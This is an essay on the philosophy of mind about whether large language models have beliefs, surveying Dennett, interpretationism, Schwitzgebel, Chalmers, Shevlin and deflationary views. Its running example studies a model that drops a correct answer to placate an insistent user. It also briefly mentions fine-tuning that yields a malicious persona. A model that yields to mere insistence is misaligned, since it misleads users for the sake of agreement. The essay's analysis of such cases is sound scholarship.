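# Whether AI systems can have beliefs

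## What it means to ask whether a language model believes something

Philosophers of mind use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. Most beliefs are mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives examples such as that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. People have recently started using the word for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) gives the example of someone telling a colleague that ChatGPT knows the colleague is a computer scientist but thinks they wrote a paper the speaker has never heard of. Some researchers consider such sentences literally true, some consider them true in a thin sense, and others call them a mistake. They disagree partly about what the systems do and partly about what the word means, and experiments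 alone can't settle what it means.

Suppose a user asks a model to plan a weekend in the capital of Spain. The model answers that the capital is Madrid, looks up trains there and picks a hotel near the Prado. The user then writes, falsely, that the government moved the capital to Seville last year. The model repeats its answer. The user insists, more sharply each time, and after four or five messages the model outputs an apology and a new itinerary for Seville. When the user asks the same question in a new conversation, the model again answers "Madrid". Did the model believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and if so, did it stop?

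### The same belief in a person

Ana, a travel agent, believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain. She takes this to be true, though she need not be thinking about it. Philosophers distinguish an occurrent belief, which a person is consciously thinking about, from a standing belief, which Ana keeps even while she sleeps. If she hears that Japan has its embassy in the Spanish capital, she infers that the embassy is in Madrid. She acts on the belief when a client asks to visit the capital and she books a train to Madrid. She will still hold the belief tomorrow. If it turns out to be false, she has made a mistake, and the client can fairly complain.

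Most of this list fits functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of its typical causes and effects. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, divide this causal role into input conditions (what leads someone to form or revise a belief), output conditions (what the belief leads them to do) and internal role conditions (how it interacts with other mental states, especially in reasoning). The client's complaint is different because it concerns what Ana ought to have thought, whereas a causal role only describes what usually happens.

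The input conditions matter in the Madrid case because most theorists take beliefs to respond to evidence. Ana would also change her mind if a friend in the Spanish civil service told her the capital had moved to Seville, and nobody would conclude that she had never believed it was Madrid. So a user's ability to persuade the model to change its answer does not by itself count against belief. It would be odd, though, if Ana gave way to mere repetition, and odder still if she woke up with her old opinion back and no new evidence for it.

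If we hold a language model to the full list, we should expect some human cases to fail it too. For example, someone with Capgras delusion says that an identical-looking impostor has replaced a family member, yet may go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find the missing relative. Philosophers disagree about whether this delusion is a belief, is not one, or is something in between.

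### Belief and its neighbours

Philosophers classify belief as a propositional attitude, which is a relation between a subject and a proposition. A proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses, so "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and its Spanish translation express the same proposition. One person could believe that proposition while another doubts it or hopes that it is true.

Desire is also an attitude to a proposition, but it has the opposite direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied only when the world matches it. If Ana wants Madrid to be sunny at the weekend and it rains, she is disappointed, but she has made a mistake only if she also believed it would be sunny.

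Knowledge requires more than belief. The traditional analysis defines it as justified true belief, and most later accounts revise this definition but keep belief as a condition. A client who is sure that Barcelona is the capital of Spain believes it but doesn't know it. The argument that a model must believe that Madrid is the capital, because it knows this and knowledge includes belief, is open to two objections. People may use "knows" of a chatbot just as loosely as "believes", in which case the premise needs the same defence as the conclusion. Some philosophers also deny that all knowledge includes belief.

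To assert something is to claim that it is the case. A tour guide can assert to a gullible visitor that Seville is the capital of Spain without believing it. A speaker can also utter a sentence without asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* presents Frege's point that someone who says "if it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not claimed that it is raining. So when a model outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", we can ask separately whether the output is an assertion and whether the model believes it.

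Credence is degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1. One standard approach ties it to betting. Suppose a ticket pays €1 if a restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. A person who would pay at most €0.75 for the ticket has a credence of 0.75 that the restaurant is open. But a person may have high credence in something without believing it. For example, someone with one ticket in a huge fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose. Many people think she may still not quite believe that it will lose, because she treats the matter as open.

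Acceptance means treating a proposition as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. In Bratman's example, a person about to climb a ladder may well believe that it is stable, but she does not accept that it is until she has checked, because a fall would be so bad. Conversely, a scientist can accept a theory as a basis for research without thinking it literally true. A model that plans a trip around Seville because a user insisted on Seville might be doing something closer to accepting than to believing.

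### How a language model produces its answer

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections carry numerical weights. During pretraining, engineers adjust those weights to improve next-token prediction. Given a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), the network computes a probability for every possible next one:

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

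A well-trained network given the text "The capital of Spain is" puts most of the probability for the next token on "Madrid". Repeatedly adding a likely token to the text and running the network again produces whole paragraphs. Developers then turn this text-completer into an assistant through post-training. They train it on example conversations, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless replies.

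*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) rejects the argument that a language model believes nothing because it only predicts tokens. The argument commits what the paper calls the redescription fallacy, which mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. It also leaves out post-training. This objection undermines one argument against belief in language models, but it does not show that they have beliefs.

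The context is the text the network processes on a given run, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. When the user writes that Seville is now the capital of Spain, that sentence enters the context but the weights don't change, so the model can answer "Madrid" again in a new conversation the next morning. Activations are the numbers the network computes from the context in order to produce the next token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from those activations, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe is also accurate on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that property, though the network may not use it.

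Many systems also give the model tools, so that its output can start a web search or make a booking and the result is added to the context. Shanahan thinks this matters for the word "belief", which he says was originally used in situations where a person engages with the world, finds something out and adjusts what they do and say. A program that only answers questions doesn't do this. A model that can open the Spanish government's website to check the user's claim about Seville comes closer, and Shanahan thinks we can gradually become less cautious about using the word as developers add capabilities.

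### Which thing would have the belief

"The model believes it" is also ambiguous because "the model" could refer to several things. It could be the trained model, meaning the architecture and its weights, which serves many conversations at once. It could be an instance, meaning one running conversation with its own context. Or it could be a persona, a character the model presents, such as the default assistant or a role a user assigns.

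The Madrid case shows the difference between the trained model, a single instance of it, and a persona. The trained model produces "Madrid" in fresh conversations on both days. The instance that argued with the user ended up saying "Seville". If the user had asked for the voice of a character in a novel where Seville is the capital, that persona would have said "Seville" from the first line, without any pressure. A critic who calls the model inconsistent has to specify which of the three contradicted itself.

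*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) surveys the arguments about what would hold a language model's beliefs. Chalmers rejects the trained model for three reasons: it is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation as instances do, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent description fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single processor may handle many conversations in parallel. This favours the instance, meaning the model running on one conversation, wherever the computation happens. But a service can switch models in the middle of a conversation, so Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties the thing we talk with to the conversation thread, which can survive such a switch.

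Birch rejects every candidate that would last through a conversation. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next, which is far too little to make a mind that persists, so the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that at each step the network draws on stored results of its earlier computation as well as on the words. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, they count 64,000 separate channels from earlier positions into the prediction at the 101st token. The two sides could agree about every number and still disagree about whether this amounts to a psychological connection or is merely a lot of data.

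Some evidence also supports attributing beliefs to personas. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, it can take on a broadly malicious character in contexts unrelated to code. That looks like a change in one character with many traits, and Beckmann and Butlin therefore count two persona-based views among the strongest candidates, along with the instance. Wilder, a machine-learning researcher, asks whether a model whose personas act very differently is a platform that simulates several agents with different beliefs, or an agent that could hold beliefs of its own beneath them. If the model is a platform, its Madrid persona and Seville persona are no more incoherent than two people who disagree.

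### Thin and robust belief

Replacing the word "belief" does not end the dispute. In Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue, a speaker mentions the "beliefs" that language models report, and the audience objects. She tries "subjective distributions", then "belief-like representations", then "pseudo-probability vectors", and the audience objects to each one. Her time runs out when she reaches "states". The speaker wants a name for whatever helps her explain the models' decisions, but her audience hears a claim that the models are like people.

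"Belief" can be meant in a thin or a robust sense. A thin belief is purely functional, meaning any state or pattern that can be used to predict and explain what a system says and does. This sense fits naturally with Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A robust belief, the kind people often attribute to one another, must meet three further requirements.

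One proposed requirement for belief is that the believer is subject to norms. On many accounts, a belief is by its nature correct only if it is true, so a false belief is a fault in the believer and not just an output somebody dislikes. If a model plans a trip to the wrong capital, the user has received a bad plan. To count as a believer on these accounts, the model must also have got something wrong itself, as a person making the same mistake would have. Other proposed norms concern how beliefs fit together. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) examines whether these norms of coherence apply to language models at all.

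Persistence requires a belief to stay in place across situations unless the believer encounters a reason to change it. A model that says Spain's capital is Madrid at nine o'clock, Seville at ten after some nagging, and Madrid again the next day fails this requirement, at least if the believer is supposed to be the trained model. If the believer is the instance, only the change at ten needs explaining.

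Thin and robust belief both relate to action, but robust belief must guide it. A system has a thin belief if attributing that belief predicts what the system does. If its words and actions sometimes conflict, we can treat the conflict as noise or attribute something else. Robust belief involves commitment. A system that robustly believes Madrid is the capital of Spain is committed to planning accordingly and to defending the claim or drawing its consequences, unless it withdraws the claim. If a model had this commitment, it would break the commitment by naming Madrid as the capital while sending the traveller, in the same itinerary, to Seville to see the capital's sights.

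Tests of behaviour bear most directly on thin belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) give a model many different questions and decisions about the same unknown fact and check whether a single inferred degree of belief predicts its responses. If it does, that supports attributing thin belief to the model, and because some of the responses are decisions, it is also some evidence that the belief guides action. The test doesn't show whether the inferred belief would survive an argument. Conversations in which someone pushes back on the model's answers can help show this, and they are most informative when they test good reasons separately from mere insistence, since a believer should yield only to the reasons.

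By reading a model's activations, researchers could learn whether the same internal state leads it both to say that Madrid is the capital of Spain and to choose a train to Madrid for a traveler going to the capital. This matters much more to philosophers who think beliefs are representations inside the believer than to those who think a belief is a pattern of dispositions.

Norms are the hardest of the three to test. Millière and Buckner note that even when a state carries information and the network demonstrably uses it, this isn't enough for the state to be correct or incorrect. That requires a theory of what the state is supposed to track, usually based on the history that selected it. Mollo and Millière propose that post-training can supply such a history when people's rankings reward factual accuracy. A critic can accept that this gives an internal state a function it may fail to perform,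 as a thermometer may, but still deny that it makes the model answerable for the failure.

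## The case for belief on functional and interpretive accounts

The simplest argument that language models have beliefs relies on a thin account of belief. If you can predict what something does by supposing that it believes certain things, and the predictions keep coming true across many situations, then it believes those things, and nothing more is required. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this position from the 1970s onwards, and the philosophers who argue today that chatbots have beliefs borrow heavily from him.

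### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett began with the practical problem of predicting what a thing will do next. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, describes the three strategies, or stances, that Dennett distinguished. In the physical stance, you predict from the laws of physics, which works for anything in principle but only for fairly simple things in practice. In the design stance, you ignore the physics and assume that the thing will do what it is for. For example, you can expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. In the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

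To use the intentional stance, you first assume that the system is rational. Then you work out which beliefs it ought to have, given what it can perceive and what has happened to it, and which desires, given its needs. You predict that it will do what is rational given those beliefs and desires, and check whether it does. For example, a dehydrated animal near a stream needs water, so you assign it a desire to drink. It can see the stream, so you assign it the belief that there is water there, and you predict that it will walk over. If it stays where it is, perhaps it believes that a predator is waiting on the bank. You can test this explanation too, because it implies that the animal will drink once the predator leaves.

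We can't predict behavior from a single belief. The animal's belief about the stream leads it to walk only if it is also thirsty and has no belief about predators, so an interpreter has to assign beliefs and desires as a package. That gives the interpreter a lot of freedom, which Dennett limits with two rules of parsimony. We should take the intentional stance only if it lets us make predictions that we can't feasibly make from the other stances, and we should not assign more specific beliefs than the predictions need.

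None of this requires the belief to exist as a separate item inside the system, such as a sentence about water stored in the animal's brain. So why think the belief is real, and not just a useful fiction of the interpreter? In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett contrasts two pictures of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about someone's insides that observers can only guess at. On the second, it is more like having style or talent. Dennett drew on both pictures, holding that beliefs are objective but that you can see them only by using the intentional stance.

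Dennett argues that someone who had only the physics would miss something true about the world. He imagines a Martian who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. A woman answers the phone, and a human who hears her side of the conversation gathers that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction by tracking an astronomical number of particles, and can't understand how the human did it so quickly. The prediction would still have come true if the husband had taken another road or bought the wine in another shop. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that such patterns absorb physical disturbances that "might as well be considered random".

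In a later paper, "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett used compression to explain how beliefs can be real patterns in behaviour. Suppose you want to send someone a picture made of black and white dots. If the dots form regular stripes, you can send a short rule instead of listing every dot. If a few dots are out of place, you can send the rule and a list of exceptions, which is still much shorter. If the dots are random, you have to send the whole list. The striped picture contains a pattern whether or not anyone has noticed it. Describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires is like sending the rule about stripes, because it summarises a great deal of behaviour very briefly, with some errors. Dennett called his position mild realism, because the pattern is really there even if individual beliefs don't correspond one to one with anything inside the system.

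### The Madrid case from the intentional stance

Frankish applies the three stances to a chatbot. Nobody can predict its replies by tracing electrical impulses through a network with billions of parameters. The design stance helps a little, since you know that developers trained the chatbot to give appropriate replies, but you can't use it to work out which reply is appropriate. If the chatbot spoke a language you didn't know, you could still predict that it would reply appropriately, but you would have no idea what it would say. To predict that, you have to treat the user's words as a meaningful question and the chatbot as having a view about the answer.

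Frankish tried this out by asking ChatGPT 3.5 about the wedding of the novelist Balzac. The model answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, that he was not in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan called Sally should go there to see where her favourite author married. Frankish thinks that you could have predicted these answers only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. The test was informal, and in another trial the model answered Paris. Still, attributing one belief accounts for the answers to half a dozen different questions, which is the kind of compression Dennett had in mind.

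The first part of the Madrid case works in the same way. If the model believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain and wants to help the user, it should pick trains to Madrid and hotels there, place the embassies there, and disagree when the user says the capital is Seville. The model does all of this until the user has insisted on Seville four or five times.

An interpreter can describe what happens next in at least two ways. Perhaps the model came to believe that the capital is Seville, or perhaps it still believes that the capital is Madrid but wants to placate the user more than it wants to correct him. These descriptions predict different behavior. Suppose the user now asks the model to post a letter to the Spanish parliament, using a tool that fills in the address without displaying it. If the model changed its mind, it should enter an address in Seville. If it was only placating the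 user, it should enter the one in Madrid, since the user won't see it. If no question or action ever distinguishes the two descriptions, a follower of Dennett would say that there is no further fact about which is right.

The answer "Madrid" in a new conversation needs no separate explanation if, as Chalmers argues, we are talking to a conversation thread and not to the trained model.

### Interpretationism and how good an explanation must be

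Interpretationism turns Dennett's strategy into a definition. A system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its behaviour well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied this view to chatbots. Lederman and Mahowald also do so in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, where they give three criteria for "well enough". The predictions must be sufficiently accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently (power), and be easy to derive (tractability).

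An ancient thinker might have explained a falling apple by its desire to reach the ground. That explanation is easy to use but has no predictive power, because we can't tell when an apple wants to fall except by watching it fall. But if we know that a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will go to a café, that she won't want another after three cups and that she may want one tomorrow. We could predict all this more accurately with atomic physics if anyone could do the calculation.

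Lederman and Mahowald use the example of a made-up professor named Lu. If you tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and then ask about Lu, the model may say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. You could correctly explain these answers by the training data, the training objective and the resulting weights, but you couldn't easily use that explanation to predict the next answer. You can predict it easily by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. This approach works even with some facts the model makes up, so if it invents a job for Lu at Harvard, you can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

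There has to be a limit to this inconsistency, because attributing beliefs to a system doesn't help predict its behavior if its answers constantly contradict one another. Lederman and Mahowald accept that if a model were radically inconsistent about Lu, it would have no beliefs about Lu, and if it were that inconsistent about everything, it would have no beliefs at all. So on this theory, whether a model has beliefs depends on the results of experiments, including those that measure how well a single inferred belief predicts its choices. But the theory gives no exact threshold, and two interpretationists could disagree about whether a model with a given error rate has beliefs.

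### New names for old things

This reasoning may be circular. If belief is just whatever makes behaviour predictable, then predictable behaviour is almost bound to count as evidence of belief. Lederman and Mahowald offer another argument, which starts from how words get their meaning.

Lederman and Mahowald challenge the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which transmits what people wrote and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. They call this view bibliotechnism, and they begin by defending it. The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet because a causal chain leads back to an author who was writing about him, even if the wind blew the page into the copier. A language model can also produce sentences nobody has written before, but they think these can inherit their meaning too. The model takes its words from human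 text and combines them intelligibly because that text was intelligible, whereas a model trained on gibberish would output gibberish.

The idea that a model's names inherit their reference from earlier use works less well for new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, had a part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But the task requires a name that nobody in the training data used for him, so there is no earlier reference for it to inherit. In a harder version, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses the names to describe it, so the things named are new as well.

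On the standard theory, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for something. If language models have intentions, they can do the same. If they don't, the intention has to come from somewhere else, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- The people who rated the model's replies in post-training. But a model without that training could plausibly do the task too.
- The developers, who may intend the model's words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to. But suppose another team built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if one team's model produced meaningful names and the other's didn't.
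- The user who wrote the prompt. But a random process could have produced the same prompt by luck.
- The reader, which they consider the best option for their opponents. But suppose that a kind of frog evolved to croak something that sounds like "rain", only on nights before it rains. A listener could learn about the weather from the croak, and it still wouldn't be a word.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that developers' design intentions can still give a model's outputs meaning and truth-value, even though no chain of human communication connects the model's names to their bearers. Someone who holds this view could accept that the outputs of the sentence-scoring team's model mean nothing until somebody decides to use it to generate text.

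Lederman and Mahowald claim only that novel reference is some evidence for beliefs, desires and intentions, and a stronger claim would be unwarranted. They are somewhat sympathetic to the reply that "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to anybody. A philosopher could also revise the theory of naming so that naming no longer requires an intention. But both replies have drawbacks that don't depend on defining belief by prediction, so the argument helps with the circularity problem.

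### Superficialism and belief*

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Eric Schwitzgebel reaches a similar conclusion with less emphasis on prediction. He compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act and react as extraverts do. Extraverts have brains that produce these dispositions, but a creature with a very different brain and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted. Likewise, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, think less of a friend's taste for wearing them, and so on. He calls the view superficialism because it makes belief depend on these surface dispositions and not on the architecture beneath them.

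His defence is mostly about why we have the word "belief". Suppose Trina believes dungarees are hideous and Jordan, whose brain works differently, "schmelieves" it. They would act, feel and reason in the same ways. If you were buying either of them a birthday present, you would want one word for what they share, and that word would soon be more useful than the two narrower ones.

The surface, for Schwitzgebel, includes conscious experience, such as surprise on finding no beer in a fridge that you thought was full of it. He therefore doesn't say that language models believe. He introduces a new term, belief* (with an asterisk), which leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* a proposition P to the extent that it:

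- consistently outputs P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about it directly;
- frequently does so when P is relevant to another question;
- rarely denies P, claims not to know, or denies what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*;
- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from P when they matter to what it is about to output;
- keeps these dispositions fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

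Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves "frequently" and "commonly" vague, as they would be in describing a personality trait. In *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023), the blog post where he first proposed the term belief*, he asked GPT-4 which element is two to the right of manganese on the periodic table. It answered iron and then, with no explanation, technetium. The correct answer is cobalt. When he repeated the question with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025, the model said iron, counted through manganese, iron and cobalt, and changed its answer to cobalt. Neither model had a belief* about which element it was. But GPT-4 contradicted him when he suggested that Nice was the capital of France, and it recommended places other than Paris to a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital, so it had something at least close to a belief* that Paris is the capital.

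Both models are old, and newer ones may well have no trouble with manganese. The contrast still shows that, by this test, the same system can have a belief* about one thing and give only inconsistent answers about another. It also shows why a single correct answer is poor evidence, since a model that picks among iron, cobalt and technetium will sometimes be right.

The fifth condition, which the 2023 post didn't include, is the one that causes trouble in the Madrid case. A user who only repeats himself adds no evidence, so a model that holds out the first time and gives in the fifth time isn't stable in the required sense. Schwitzgebel would ask what we want the attribution for. A travel company could reasonably say that its chatbot believes* Madrid is the capital if it wants to know what the chatbot will tell ordinary customers, but it shouldn't if it is worried about customers who argue.

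### Quasi-belief and the question of consciousness

Chalmers uses a similar term, quasi-belief. A system has a quasi-belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. The term leaves open whether the system really believes it. An interpretationist can drop the "quasi", because on her view belief requires nothing more. Someone who thinks belief needs a conscious subject, or a particular kind of inner representation, can keep the "quasi" and still agree about which quasi-beliefs the system has. Belief* differs mainly because Schwitzgebel lists the dispositions it consists of and leaves out consciousness specifically, while Chalmers leaves open everything that belief might need beyond interpretable behaviour.

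On Dennett's view and on Lederman and Mahowald's, real belief does not require consciousness. Lederman and Mahowald point out that on many philosophical views fish and spiders have beliefs, and that we can say so without settling what it is like to be a spider. Frankish also says that the beliefs he attributes to a chatbot need not be conscious thoughts, or even explicitly encoded anywhere. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes room for the same position without adopting a full theory of belief. It argues that our ordinary practice gives us a defeasible reason to attribute beliefs to language models, so long as we understand belief in metaphysically undemanding terms, but it recommends much more caution about attributing consciousness to them.

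Schwitzgebel disagrees about belief proper. Someone might say everything we would expect from a person who finds dungarees hideous, while inwardly feeling delighted by them or experiencing nothing but the sound of a trumpet. We would hesitate to say that she finds them hideous. He thinks that when we ask what a friend believes, we want to know what goes through her mind as well as what she will do. So an entity without conscious experience could at best be an in-between case, with some important parts of belief but not others.

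The common reply that psychologists speak of unconscious attitudes and biases doesn't really answer Schwitzgebel. He doesn't require a person to be conscious of every belief, only to be disposed to have certain experiences, and people with unconscious biases are still conscious people. A better reply for the interpretationist is that the trumpet case involves the wrong experiences, and it is less clear what we should say when there are none. Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree about that case. He also expects the asterisk to disappear in practice. Suppose a nursing robot left the pills in a drawer yesterday and somebody moved them while it was away. When it returns to the drawer to fetch them, its colleagues will say that it believes they are still there. After enough years of this, asking whether the robot really believes may sound like a philosopher's quibble, though that would reflect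 a change in what "belief" means rather than a discovery about robots.

### Belief by degrees

The accounts so far treat belief as something a system either has or lacks, with some vagueness at the border. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026, *Frontiers in Psychology*) proposes several scales instead. Shevlin first distinguishes deep from shallow mental concepts. The concept of nausea is deep because we expect nausea to involve particular bodily mechanisms, while the concept of belief is relatively shallow. If we met aliens who had art and industry but none of our emotions or sensations, we might have to drop most of our psychological vocabulary, but we could hardly understand them without attributing beliefs and desires to them.

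Other philosophers think belief depends on particular inner mechanisms. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs involve inner symbols with a definite structure. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that evidence against our beliefs puts us in an unpleasant motivational state, and that beliefs grow stronger over time if left alone. A language model probably doesn't meet their standard. Shevlin replies that whether such mechanisms are essential to belief depends on what we want to study. Someone studying vertebrate eyes will treat one type of light receptor as essential to vision, but someone who wants to understand insect vision too needs a more general definition, because insects use a different type. Similarly, we may need a more general definition of belief if we are studying intelligent systems in general. He admits that we might not find anything that human and machine beliefs have in common.

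He borrows the idea of scales from Andy Egan, who used it for delusions that seem to be partly belief and partly imagination. A state can be more or less responsive to evidence, more or less available for inferences on other topics, and more or less bound up with emotion. Human beliefs already vary a great deal on these scales. For example, a person's religious beliefs differ on them from her belief about where she left her glasses. The model's state about Madrid would score high on inference, since it affects answers about trains, embassies and hotels, and low on emotion, as far as anyone can tell. Its score on evidence would be mixed, and the model would lose what it picked up from the user when the conversation ended.

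A profile of scores describes the case better than a yes or no. But the scales alone don't establish where belief begins, so a critic could accept every score and still conclude that the state isn't belief. In places, Shevlin calls it a "belief or belief-like" state, which is compatible with that conclusion.

### Does this make belief too cheap?

If a system has beliefs whenever attributing them helps predict its behavior, then perhaps far too many things have beliefs. The standard examples are a thermostat, the 1966 chatbot ELIZA and a giant lookup table, and they need different answers.

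A thermostat acts as if it believed that the room is too cold and wanted to warm it up. Dennett was willing to attribute some belief to it, but his rule against overly specific beliefs allows that belief very little content, because the thermostat can't distinguish a room from a boiler or a tank of fish. At most, as Frankish reports Dennett's view, it believes that something is too something. And since the design stance already predicts what a thermostat will do, attributing the belief adds almost nothing. In the Balzac case, by contrast, the design stance gave us no idea what the model would say.

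ELIZA played a psychotherapist by repeating people's statements back to them and asking things like how that made them feel. Some users responded to it as if it understood, but attributing beliefs to ELIZA leads to bad predictions. If ELIZA believed a user who said she was going to Madrid, it would mention trains or planes when she asked how to get there. Lederman and Mahowald say that the hypothesis that ELIZA is a lookup table predicts its mistakes much better. A user who insists after an hour's conversation that ELIZA has beliefs is therefore wrong by the interpretationist's standard, which is how well the attribution explains ELIZA's behavior, not how the conversation feels.

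The giant lookup table is a harder case for interpretive accounts. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length and looks up each reply. It behaves like an intelligent person, so we can predict its replies by attributing beliefs to it, just as we would with a person, yet almost everybody feels that it believes nothing.

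One reply is that no such machine could exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts only 100 tokens long is

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

while the observable universe contains something like $10^{80}$ atoms. A language model, whose weights fit into some hundreds of gigabytes, can't have stored its replies in this way. It has to produce answers to questions that no one has asked before from a description vastly smaller than the list of answers. So whatever else a language model is, it isn't Block's machine.

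That reply answers the claim that chatbots merely look things up, but it doesn't save interpretationism from the counterexample. Interpretationism is a theory of what belief is, and even an impossible machine can test such a theory. The reply also appeals to the model's internal workings, which interpretationists say don't matter. The belief hypothesis does very well for Block's machine on accuracy, power and tractability, since nobody could use the table itself to predict anything. Schwitzgebel similarly acknowledges that, on purely behavioural versions of superficialism, even a solid block of balsa wood would believe that dungarees are hideous if it always acted like someone who did. An interpretationist has to accept something of this kind. Anyone who can't will also want a condition on internal workings. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, for example, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both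 internal representations and dispositions to act.

Chess computers fall between the thermostat and the person. You can hardly play against one without thinking about what it wants and whether it has noticed the threat to its queen. Dennett was happy to say that it has beliefs. Shevlin answers that its "beliefs" are only about chess and lead only to conclusions about chess, whereas a language model's cover nearly everything people write about, combine with each other, and, in systems with tools, also guide action. A scale helps here because it lets us grant that the chess computer has something belief-like without treating it as equal to the chatbot, or the chatbot as equal to Ana.

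### Explaining the behaviour without belief

The functional case would be weaker if we could explain the success of belief talk some other way. The best-known attempt is Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), which concerns the bare language model, before anyone builds a product around it. Shanahan worries that words like "knows" and "believes" make us see these systems as more human than they are, and recommends that we keep reminding ourselves how they work. If you give a bare model the text "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it continues with "Neil Armstrong". On his account, you have asked which words are likely to come next in text of this kind. The model would continue a sentence about where Frodo went after the destruction of the Ring in the same way, with "the Shire". He concludes that a bare model isn't a believer, even if a larger system with tools comes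 closer.

Interpretationists can agree with much of this. A model without post-training will continue a flat-earther's blog as a flat-earther would, so no single set of beliefs predicts its output. We predict it better by assuming that it continues whatever text it is given. Shevlin notes that models before post-training shift between voices and personalities, while consumer chatbots keep to a fairly stable character. The disagreement is about that character. Shanahan and colleagues later suggested treating it as role-play. On this view, we can talk about the character's beliefs to make sense of what it does, as we do with a character in a novel, without thinking that anyone really has them. Shevlin objects that role-play normally needs a player. When an actor improvises an angry man, the anger is fictional, but the actor really does intend to seem angry, and that intention explains the performance.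 Goldstein and Lederman raise the same worry, arguing that if no one is playing the character, we still need to explain why it behaves so predictably.

The role-play theorist could point to the training data. Shevlin compares this to a Surrealist parlour game in which players add to a drawing while seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result makes sense although nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison suits bare models better than an assistant that searches the web, takes in new information and works with other agents. That seems right, but it shows only that the pattern is robust, and the two sides still disagree about whether a robust pattern is a believer.

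Fintan Mallory locates the fiction in the user rather than the machine. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless, but that we make believe they are meaningful. On the leading theories, meaning requires communicative intentions or conventions, which the chatbots of the time lacked. We play with a child's doll in the same way, and we read a map this way when we say that the Italian town of Crotone is on the arch of the boot. We only pretend that Italy is a boot, but we still learn where Crotone is. Similarly, someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" learns a fact through make-believe. Mallory also defends the secretary who asked ELIZA's inventor to leave the room while she talked to it. If she had really thought that the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about turning it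 off at night, so she was more like someone crying at the theatre.

Mallory's view undercuts one argument for attributing beliefs to language models. If people who say that ChatGPT "thinks" something are mostly pretending, their way of talking is no evidence that it does. But the argument from prediction is unaffected. Mallory treats a chatbot's reliability as a separate matter that depends on its data and architecture, and he says that a neural network may contain representations even if its text means nothing. Supposing that a model takes Madrid to be the capital of Spain helps us predict which train it will actually book, whereas pretending that a doll is hungry doesn't help us predict anything about the doll. Mallory doesn't mention consciousness in his argument. He bases it on chatbots' lack of intentions and of a place in our conventions, and he limits his claim to chatbots that existed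 when he wrote.

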